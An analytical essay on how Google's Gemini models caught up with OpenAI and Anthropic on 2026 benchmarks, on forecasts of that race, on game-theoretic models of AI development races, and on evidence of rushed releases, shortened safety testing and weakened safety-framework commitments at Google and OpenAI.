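Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October. Claude Opus 5.5 led that day with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55, according to the Chinese technology writer 老编聊科技 (*Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon the next day, and it scored 59. Google could hardly have trained Carbon for the new index, because private test data or hidden answers made up 60% of it.

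Carbon met the loosest standard for catching up, a published benchmark win, but Google had not yet caught up in generally available models. It gave Carbon first to a few cybersecurity organisations and set no date for releasing it to everyone else. Ordinary subscribers still had Argon, which scored nine points lower.

Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, was more useful to customers. It scored 61 on 18 November, when Carbon stood at 60. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon had replaced Argon in the Gemini app.

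As of 28 October, no model had scored higher than Carbon, so the two models above Neon must have come out in the three weeks after that date. Carbon's lead ended in the same three weeks. Google's lag on this index was thus three weeks at most when Neon came out. The day before, when Argon was still the best Gemini that customers could use, the lag was at least ten weeks.

### Where Carbon trailed, and the case that Google seldom led

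Carbon came first in four of the index's nine tests and was strongest in science, difficult reasoning, factual knowledge and office automation. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon scored 59 points on a separate index of coding agents, which write and run code by themselves, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62. On long assignments like those a consultant might do, Carbon trailed models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot, whose model was Kimi K3.1 Pro.

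Carbon was also slow. Huxiu reported that Vals AI, another independent tester, found Carbon took more than twice as long as Argon on financial and tax tasks, and that its accuracy on the financial tasks fell slightly, from 67.7% to 67.2%. In legal research, Carbon came first but needed almost 52 minutes per task, about 20 more than Argon.

Carbon also invented more answers than Argon. On a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%, but this rate covers only the questions that a model did not get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of admitting that it did not know. Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly and Argon 48%, so wrong answers rose only from about 2% of all questions to about 5%. The hallucination rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

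FutureSearch's forecaster doubts that Google was at the frontier much. He tested Gemini models on forecasting and research tasks and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was briefly competitive but the 1.5, 2 and 2.5 Pro models never were. In August 2026 he estimated that Google was about 12 months behind. The gap in Epoch AI's scores was just under eight months on the same day.

His tests resemble the work his own company sells, and he published no scores with the claim. But labs have little opportunity to tune their models for a small private test, while they can for a public ranking. Stanford HAI warns that a model's high place on Chatbot Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site. Google's 39 days in first place on Epoch AI's index also fit his view better than the headlines of 2025 do. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led that index on release, though only for 16 days.

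Neon weakens the argument that Google's best results depend on which test is used. On a later version of the coding index it scored 59, about level with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which both scored 58. It cost $6.86 per task, compared with $15.47 for Fable 5.2 and $12.61 for Opus 5.5. Three months earlier, Google had been furthest behind in coding.

### The forecasts of 2026

Several people published forecasts about Gemini that were specific enough to check:

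| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch, June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Pro released around 1 July | Google cancelled it |
| Kan and colleagues, 7 August | No chance that Google leads again | Carbon first on 28 October |
| FutureSearch, August | Gemini 4 released around 15 June 2027 | Argon released on 13 October 2026 |
| FutureSearch, August | 72% chance that Gemini 4 reaches the top five before 2028 | Carbon first on 28 October |
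| FutureSearch, 16 October | A Gemini model first around November 2027 | Carbon first 12 days later |

Kan and colleagues based their view on departures from Google, its sales of chips to competitors and the poor reception of Gemini 3.5 Flash. They considered the strongest objection, that new leaders could start afresh and might do better, but rejected it because they blamed a slow and timid company culture, which they thought new leaders would not fix.

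They were wrong within 82 days. They said Google could no longer reach "SOTA" (state of the art) but did not define the term, so they could argue that a model with a one-point lead and hardly any users does not qualify. No publicly available Gemini model led the Artificial Analysis index between late April and early December 2026. But a forecast of zero is wrong even if the win is narrow or lucky. They also wrote that they did not expect Gemini 4 to reverse Google's decline, and by November a Gemini 4 model that customers could use had moved Google from eighth or ninth place to third.

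They mistakenly treated Google's released models as a guide to what it could build next. Culture and staffing may well hurt Gemini in the long run, but they change much more slowly than rankings, which can change in a day. They did better in their July note to clients, which predicted that Meta and xAI would probably pass Google by the end of the year. Both were ahead of Google in early September, but it had passed them again by late November.

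FutureSearch ruled out a release before November because Google had begun pre-training Gemini 4 in late July, such runs take a hundred days or more, post-training takes further months, and a 30-day government review follows. Its 80% interval for the release date began on 15 March 2027, five months after the actual release. It dismissed industry observers who expected the model in late 2026, though their estimate was much closer.

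Argon reached selected users only about ten weeks after the run began. Google may have released an early version from the unfinished run, or given the Gemini 4 name to a model with a different base. FutureSearch had considered early versions, but they barely changed its estimate. It had also noticed that OpenAI reportedly marketed the gains from one planned GPT-6 as GPT-5.5. Companies choose their models' names, so a forecast about "Gemini 4" depends partly on which model Google gives that name.

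The forecaster had also overcorrected for his last mistake. In June he had expected Gemini 3.5 Pro within weeks, and FutureSearch thought it highly likely to compete for first place. When it did not appear, he concluded that delays were now normal at Google, and the date he forecast next was eight months too late.

In October he forecast that Gemini would take about another year to reach first place, based on Argon's debut, which he counted as ninth. His way of counting rows made Argon look further from the top than it was among models, but Carbon took first place on any count. The forecast did not require the leading model to be public. If it had, it would still have been unresolved in early December.

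FutureSearch's best forecast was a 72% chance of a place in the top five, partly because it took Google's record into account. Both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had gone straight to first place on release. A common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened. The 72% forecast gets an error of 0.08 by this method, compared with 1, the worst possible score, for a forecast of zero.

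A crude calculation from Epoch AI's record would also have put Google's chance of taking the lead well above zero. Google's models accounted for two of the 17 changes of lead since February 2024. If the lead kept changing every seven weeks, it would change about ten more times between August 2026 and the end of 2027. With a 2 in 17 chance each time, Google would have about a 71% probability of leading at least once. This assumes that Google's chances at each change were no worse than before, which Kan and colleagues would have denied, but those chances would have had to be far worse to bring the overall probability near zero.

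## How a close rival brings releases forward

By the end of 2025, Google and OpenAI were so close that either could lose first place within weeks. This creates release pressure, the push to release a model earlier than planned because a rival has released one or is about to. Developers test and correct a model before releasing it, so a company that hurries may release a less safe one. In 2013, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published a mathematical model of this trade-off between speed and safety.

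### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model uses these quantities:

- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI. Each team's c is a random number between 0 and µ.
- **µ** is the highest possible capability. If µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
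- **s** is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team dislikes losing to another. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **D** is the leader's advantage, the best team's capability minus the second-best team's.

A team's score is its capability c minus its safety level s, and the team with the highest score wins, so each added unit of safety slows a team by one unit. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

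Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by lowering its own safety below s − D, because it has to make up for its lower capability. Overtaking is then worth almost s − D to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower prefers to overtake if

s − D > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > D/e. A leader that chose more safety than this would soon find the follower ahead. It would trim its own precautions to get back in front, the follower would trim again, and so on until the leader's safety fell to D/e. At that point the follower no longer gains from competing. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the winner's safety level is the smaller of 1 and D/e:

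s = min(1, D/e)

If e is 0.8 and the leader has an advantage of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If its advantage is only 0.1, its safety drops to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%. The leader cannot keep its safety at 0.75 in the close race, because the follower could then win with a safety level of almost 0.65. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.65 to the follower, compared with 0.15 for letting the leader win.

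A fast catch-up reduces the lead, D. In this model the more capable team still wins, so a follower that improves without overtaking makes the winner less safe but does not change who wins. If the follower does overtake, its own lead is very small at first. The formula gives no safety when two teams are level, which is hard to believe of any real company, so it is more useful for estimating the direction of the effect than its size.

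The paper also compared races in which teams know nothing about capabilities, know only their own, or know everyone's. With e = 1 and µ = 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here, partly because the best two are likely to be closer. The leader's average advantage is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But if teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

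In the model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about any team's capabilities, because taking slightly fewer precautions then improves a team's chance of winning only slightly. A leader that knows it has a close rival has to cut precautions much more. Google and OpenAI are therefore in one of the riskier situations, since public rankings of AI models let each see how close the other is, although each also has unreleased models that the other cannot see.

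### Safety that sells, repeated races and the cost of haste

In the 2013 model, every precaution reduces speed, but some safety work also improves the product. Google made LaMDA safer and better at conversation by training it further on labelled examples. If each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, the follower has to cut its precautions twice as far to make up the same gap, and the winner's safety doubles, from 0.125 to 0.25 in the close race above. Nobody gains by skipping a precaution that takes no time or helps sell the product. The model therefore applies best to precautions that customers never notice, such as testing whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon.

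It also assumes that one team wins everything, which has not been true of chatbots so far. ChatGPT more than doubled its weekly users between spring 2025 and September 2026, although OpenAI lost first place several times in that time. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race of many rounds in which teams earn money from their existing products and share each round's income in proportion to their speed. A team that works 1.5 times as fast as its only rival gets 60% of the income.

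If losing one release does a company so little harm, e is small for that release, and a close race may not be dangerous. With e at 0.1, an advantage of 0.1 is enough for the leader to take every precaution. But a company may expect AI to speed up AI research so much that whoever is ahead at the right moment will stay ahead. That company would treat each release as part of a race it could lose for good, and e would be large. How much the 2013 model applies to Google and OpenAI therefore depends heavily on what their managers believe about the future.

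A hurried release can also hurt the company that makes it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety risk losing everything they have earned, and the risk grows the more often they ignore it. Lawsuits can punish real companies in a similar way. In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported the family's allegation that Altman had moved up the deadline for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to compete with Google. But the suit came 15 months after GPT-4o's release, and the threat of a lawsuit that far off may not stop a manager worried about a rival's launch next week.

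### Later models and an experiment

Later researchers have challenged the 2013 model's results on both catching up and information. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, found that catching up can reduce danger. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly close behind, the follower is willing to gamble on a risky technology to get ahead. Once it has caught up, it has less need to gamble, so the risk to everyone falls.

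Knowing a rival's capability can also make a race less intense. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), states that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically if they are close. Overall, public information was less dangerous than private information unless a small lead was very likely to decide the race. This is compatible with the 2013 results, because the highest score always wins in the 2013 model, however small the margin.

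*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that raise a shared risk of disaster as they develop the technology. They develop it further when each is slower to learn what the other is doing. If trust is low, they continue until disaster is certain.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow their progress so that safety research could keep up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. Later that year, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modeled when two companies would slow down out of self-interest. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the companies can change their own speed at any time. Once the better AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would end both companies' profits.

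The outcome depends on four numbers: λ, the effective hazard, an overall measure of how dangerous racing is; g, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed; α, how fast a company's profit grows with its own capability; and β, how fast its profit shrinks as the rival improves.

| Effective hazard | Outcome | Range if g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Companies that start level cannot keep up joint restraint | Below 0.5 |
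| Between the two limits | Either racing or restraint can last | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint can last, but unconditional racing cannot | Above 1 |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Both would be better off if both held back, but neither gains by slowing down alone against a rival that will race whatever happens. When restraint works, the leader slows down, the follower catches up, and both then advance only as fast as safety research does. The gap closes and the outcome is safe, whereas the 2013 formula gives almost no safety when there is no gap. The results differ because these companies keep watching each other and can punish a rival that speeds up, while the teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions for a single prize.

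For the same reason, secrecy makes restraint harder. If companies see each other's models only at release, a company that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival notices.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees with the 2013 paper that more labs make each one race harder. In Gan's calculation, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months if one rule limited them all. The 18 months is an assumption taken from a scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition to match that scenario's pace, so the comparison illustrates how much competition could matter but does not measure it.

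In Gan's model, if all labs published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less. Gan also expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, OpenAI and four other companies signed on 29 September 2026, because it commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed.

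There is little evidence about how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe and moved one step, or chose Unsafe, moved 1.5 steps and earned more money. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

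The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose Unsafe more when behind and less when ahead, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

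The experiment supports the idea that competitors copy each other's haste. Its evidence that being ahead or behind matters is weaker, because only the effect of the opponent's last choice was statistically significant in every version of the analysis. The researchers had planned neither test in advance, so both results need confirming. In the 2013 model, a close race makes the leader cut corners too, while in the experiment the pressure to do so was mostly on the player who was behind. Players risked only their own winnings, so the game could not show how people treat a danger to everyone.

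### Four release dates

Two launches can fall close together by chance, so their timing alone does not show that one company reacted to the other. If Google and OpenAI each made ten announcements a year on random days, about four pairs in five years would fall within a day of each other. Better evidence would be a record of the launch date a company had planned and its reason for changing it.

| Release | Date | Rival's launch or event | Gap |
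|---|---|---|---|
| Image input for GPT-4 | 25 September 2023 | Gemini 1.0, 6 December 2023 | 72 days before |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Google's developer conference, 14 May 2024 | 1 day before |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 23 days after |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, on Artificial Analysis' index by 17 November 2026 | About a day after |

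#### Image input in 2023

In September 2023, The Information reported that OpenAI was rushing to add image features to GPT-4 before Google released Gemini. Google had already shared Gemini with a few outside companies. OpenAI had shown its image feature in March but had given it only to Be My Eyes, which makes technology for people who are blind or have low vision.

The report relied on one unnamed person and gave no earlier planned date. It is reasonable evidence that OpenAI wanted to be first, but it does not show that customers got the feature sooner. The feature had already been in limited use for six months, so OpenAI might have been ready to release it anyway. Gemini was still ten weeks away, so any rush was unnecessary, but a company that doesn't know its rival's schedule may still hurry.

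#### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's developer conference (Fortune, 2024). Palazzolo and Huang, in *OpenAI's Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA 'Her'*, wrote that OpenAI might have drawn some attention away from Google. Google previewed its own assistant the same day. Android Central's *Google showcases a potential answer to GPT-4o ahead of I/O* (2024) said that OpenAI's timing was deliberate.

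That is probably right, since the date of Google's conference was public. But a company that wants to upstage a rival can also hold back a finished product until the best day, so the date alone cannot show whether OpenAI released GPT-4o early, late or on schedule.

Lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that Altman learned of Google's plans for 14 May 2024 and ordered GPT-4o to be launched the day before, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. A press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, said that OpenAI had compressed its safety testing "to beat Google's Gemini to market". This wording is inaccurate, because Gemini had been available since December 2023 and Google was expected only to present updates.

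The allegation that Altman moved the date could still be true, but it comes from a complaint, which gives only one side's account. OpenAI's internal messages could settle the question. The Sun Journal reported separately that testers fitted their evaluations into one week despite employees' objections. This suggests OpenAI treated the launch date as fixed, whatever its reason for choosing it.

#### The code red of 2025

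The best evidence that pressure from a rival moved a release date is the code red Altman declared at OpenAI on 1 December 2025, 13 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. He told employees to put off plans for advertisements in ChatGPT and concentrate on improving the models, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*.

On 5 December, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 forward from later that month to 9 December. Sun (2025) relayed this report, along with news that OpenAI was delaying work on AI agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*, some employees had reportedly asked for a later date so they could improve the model further.

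Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Her statement does not contradict The Verge's report. OpenAI could not have trained a new frontier model in the ten days after Altman's memo, so GPT-5.2 must already have been well advanced, but Google's launch could still have changed when OpenAI released it.

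If The Verge's unnamed sources were right, OpenAI brought the release forward by less than three weeks, from a date later in December. It also moved staff from other projects, which can speed up a release without making it less safe. The employees who asked for more time wanted to improve the model, and the report did not say they were worried about its safety. The case is good evidence for pressure to release sooner, but not for the claim in the 2013 model that the extra speed comes from taking fewer precautions.

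The code red sped up one product but delayed advertising and agents, because OpenAI could not put everyone on ChatGPT and keep to its other plans. OpenAI may also have overestimated the threat from Gemini 3. According to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, Altman later said that the model had affected ChatGPT less than he had feared, and he expected to end the code red in January.

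#### Google's releases in 2026

Google was far behind in the summer of 2026, by about eight months on Epoch AI's index, and it cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro instead of rushing it out. This fits the 2013 formula, in which a follower that is far behind gains nothing by cutting corners because it would lose anyway. But Google probably cancelled the model because it wasn't good enough. Kan and colleagues had heard that it was only about as good as one Anthropic had released in November 2025.

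Google then released four models in seven weeks. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the last of them on 18 November, a day after Artificial Analysis reported on OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 models. Neon's launch was probably not a response to GPT-6.2, because Google made Neon available that day through its API, its business platform and the Gemini app, which would be difficult to arrange overnight. No report has named a different date that Google had planned for Neon.

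Google had also decided to release models more often well before the autumn. In July, Pichai said Google was aiming for "almost a monthly cadence" with its Gemini 3 Flash models, 9to5Google reported. The four Flash models that Fortune counted between May and early September came about 35 days apart on average. The four autumn models came about 16 days apart, so Google sped up further than Pichai had said it would.

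Competition is a plausible reason for both the original plan and the faster pace, but there is no direct evidence that a particular OpenAI or Anthropic release moved any of the four dates. Google may have had more launches because it divided the same progress into smaller steps, not because it finished its work sooner. Neon scored only one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had announced three weeks earlier. Google also did not hurry to release Carbon to customers, even though the model had taken first place.

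## What happened to safety testing and disclosure

A company can release a model sooner by moving staff from other projects, as OpenAI did in December 2025, or by spending less time on safety tests. Staff at both Google and OpenAI have described shorter or weaker checks since ChatGPT's launch, and Google published the main safety results for one of its best models more than a month after releasing it. But in the autumn of 2026, when the top models were only a point or two apart, Google twice kept a new flagship from the public for 13 days and published a safety report of more than 90 pages, so pressure from rivals only partly explains the weaker checks and late disclosure.

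### Google's faster reviews in 2023

In January 2023 the New York Times reported that Google planned to approve AI products faster. The newspaper had seen a company presentation describing a "green lane", a quicker route through the reviews in which staff look for and try to reduce possible harms. Teams building AI would carry out some of their own reviews, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Altman replied publicly that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

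Six current and former employees of Google and Meta described pressure to move faster at both companies in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. Meta's staff had circulated memos asking for quicker approvals. Three months before ChatGPT, Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot, which changed the subject if a user asked about religion. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe". Pressure at both companies within two months of ChatGPT's launch is good evidence that competition was a cause, because a habit peculiar to Google would not explain the pressure at Meta.

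It is less clear what protection Google gave up. Some employees complained that the old review process had kept new technology from the public mainly because managers feared bad publicity. If they were right, Google could shorten the process without putting users in more danger. Google spokesperson Lily Lin said the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe".

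Timnit Gebru had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until she lost her job in a dispute over a paper criticising large language models. She doubted that the change meant much, because the people who warned of harm had never had any power. She thought Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation, and that ChatGPT might have given it one. If she was right, competition prompted the change, and internal reviewers had little power to resist it.

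Google may already have been planning to release a chatbot when ChatGPT appeared. It had released a limited version of LaMDA through an app in August 2022, and Blake Lemoine, the engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient, said the company had meant to release it fully by the end of that year. If so, ChatGPT affected how quickly Google released a chatbot more than whether it did.

The most specific evidence of haste comes from Bloomberg, which reported in April 2023 that testers inside Google had called Bard a "pathological liar". The report drew on internal documents and 18 current and former employees, according to InsideHook. Bard gave potentially fatal advice on scuba diving and landing a plane. In February an employee wrote, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." According to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*,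 almost 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed with it.

Digital Trends reported that in March Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled an evaluation that found Bard could cause harm and was not ready. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. Google opened Bard to the public as a preview soon after. Other employees told Bloomberg that the company's checks worked well and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

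Google's decision to overrule its own evaluation matters more than the testers' insults, since every chatbot of the time made things up and testers are supposed to find faults. The formal evaluation produced a warning, and Google launched Bard anyway. The race with OpenAI is a likely cause, because Bard had a 100-day deadline. But Digital Trends also described managers who complained that ethical concerns got in the way of "real work" and discouraged an employee from working on fairness. Such attitudes could have weakened the review even without a competitor.

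### Google's promises in 2025

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind obtained a promise that nobody would use its technology for military purposes. In 2018, after employees protested against a contract to analyse images from Pentagon drones, Google published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped that pledge in 2025, according to FutureSearch. By 2026 it was selling AI to armed forces, and its agreement with the Pentagon allowed "any lawful government purpose".

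The chatbot race with OpenAI does little to explain why Google dropped the pledge. The pledge had not delayed any Gemini release, and dropping it let Google compete for military contracts. Other AI companies want those contracts too, so competition may have played a part, though not the kind of competition that leads companies to shorten safety tests.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, limits and risks. Google had made public commitments on safety reporting at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). About three weeks after the release, it published a six-page card, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome", according to *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*.

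On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with details of specific tests, its fullest account of the dangers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to TIME, Google reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. By then the model had lost first place on Epoch AI's index, where OpenAI's o3 had been ahead of it for 12 days.

In an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI in August 2025, sixty British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They also objected that Google had not named the outside organisations that tested the model. A Google spokesperson then told TIME that the company had shared it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and with outside experts including Apollo Research and Dreadnode. Google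 had earlier called any suggestion that it had gone back on its word "inaccurate".

Google's best defence is that it had promised to report its models' capabilities publicly but had not promised to do so on the day of release. It also called the first version a preview. Some safety researchers add that launch day is the wrong time to focus on, because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before customers get it. But people who rely on a published report to decide whether a model is safe need the report when they start using the model.

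Google had a strong competitive reason to release the model, which put it in first place, but that does not explain why the model card was late. If Google had finished its tests before the release, it could probably have published a summary within days, and the delay suggests that nobody inside or outside the company insisted on one. If it was still testing in April, it had released the model before finishing its safety work, and competition is a more likely cause of the delay.

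### OpenAI's shorter tests

Testers reportedly had one week for GPT-4o, far less than the months OpenAI spent on GPT-4. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that such short tests had become normal and that staff and outside groups had only days to test new models. Eight people familiar with the matter also said that testing had fewer resources and was less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

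One current tester called the change "reckless" and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes the tester and names Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also linked the shorter tests to the race. These articles all repeat the Financial Times's report, so they are not independent evidence. But that report draws on eight people, which makes it much harder to dismiss than if it relied on one, and it agrees with what is known about GPT-4o.

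OpenAI gave its side four days later in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to match that pace. Experts would still do longer studies, which it called "deep dives". This is a reasonable argument for small updates, because a few days may be enough to check the differences between a new model and a similar one that testers already know well.

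Frequent releases also make long tests more burdensome. In the year to March 2026, OpenAI set a new record on Epoch AI's index about every seven weeks. If it had tested each of those models for six months, it would have had almost four in testing at any time, and each would have been half a year old at launch. OpenAI could afford to hire more testers, but it could not wait six months without falling behind. The burden of testing and the pressure of the race are therefore overlapping explanations.

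Automated tests check only for dangers somebody has already thought of. GPT-4's outside testers had months to look for others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Testers who have only a week have little time to find those ways before users do.

Outsiders do not know whether the shorter tests missed a serious danger. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or hacking, even without safeguards. If that was right, the company could shorten those tests with little risk to the public. But in the same document, OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to reach dangerous levels soon, and testing for only a few days would be much riskier by then.

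Some former staff blame OpenAI's priorities. Jan Leike, who had led its work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders about safety strategy. Windows Central cited his departure and the Financial Times report as signs that OpenAI was putting products before safety. Leike left the same month OpenAI launched GPT-4o, but the disagreement had gone on for some time, so it cannot have been only about that launch. Managers who care less about safety will also yield to competitive pressure sooner, so the effects of culture are hard to separate from those of competition.

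### Rules that take a rival's safeguards into account

Google and OpenAI each have a safety framework, which is written rules on which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if they appear. Both frameworks now let the company consider a rival's weaker safeguards when deciding how strict to be.

OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model has High capability if, for example, it could give someone with basic training real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards before it releases such a model. A model has Critical capability if it creates a new kind of danger, for example because it can improve itself without human researchers. Such a model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has worked out what those safeguards should be.

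A section on "marginal risk" allows an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats the same issue as one of several factors in judging whether a release is acceptable:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What matters about the rival | It has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | Its public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards |
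| Effect | OpenAI may require fewer safeguards | Google may judge that its own release adds little risk |
| Limit on risk | The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | The remaining risk must be acceptable |
| Public notice | OpenAI must announce the change | No such condition |
| Minimum level | Stricter than the rival, with information to prove it | None for safeguards against misuse; security against theft may match that of similar models |

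OpenAI's clause is more explicit about lowering standards, but it is also stricter, because OpenAI would have to tell the public if it used the exception. Google could treat a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to accept weaker ones itself without anyone outside the company knowing.

The argument behind both clauses is sound if a rival's model has no safeguards, because anyone who wants dangerous help can already get it and safeguards on a second model prevent very little. The argument is much weaker if the rival's safeguards partly work. Suppose they fail against one attacker in ten, and Google releases an equally capable model whose safeguards also fail against one in ten. If the failures are independent, 19% of attackers now succeed with at least one of the models. That is almost double the share who succeeded before Google's release, even though its safeguards are as good as the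 rival's.

The minimum level matters if several companies use such clauses at once. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a model whose safeguards rate 5. OpenAI may drop to just above 5. If the rival has the same rule, it cannot use OpenAI's change as a reason to go lower, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. The least careful developer still sets the standard, but the clauses don't push it any lower. OpenAI wrote that it added this condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Google's framework sets no such minimum for misuse and relies on Google's own judgment of what is acceptable.

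Google has said that it considers other companies because security is a collective-action problem, in which one developer's precautions are worth much less if others do not take them (Google DeepMind, 2025). A thief who wants a powerful model will steal the least protected one. But the same reasoning gives every company an excuse to wait for the others to act first. In its 2026 framework, Google recommends its highest level of security for AI that could replace a whole team of its researchers, and stresses that the entire field must adopt that level.

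Vague wording in their safety frameworks would give both companies wide discretion even without a rival. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called OpenAI's standard for High models "super vague" because it does not make clear how much assurance is enough. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged Google's 2026 version an improvement overall, partly because it added lower thresholds that catch a danger before it becomes severe. But the review found the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

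At both companies, the people who approve a release work for the business that gains from it. At OpenAI, a safety group makes recommendations, senior managers decide, and a board committee oversees them. At Google, a forum inside DeepMind approves new models (Google, 2026). FutureSearch considers Google's arrangement weaker because OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can control the board and has the final say on safety.

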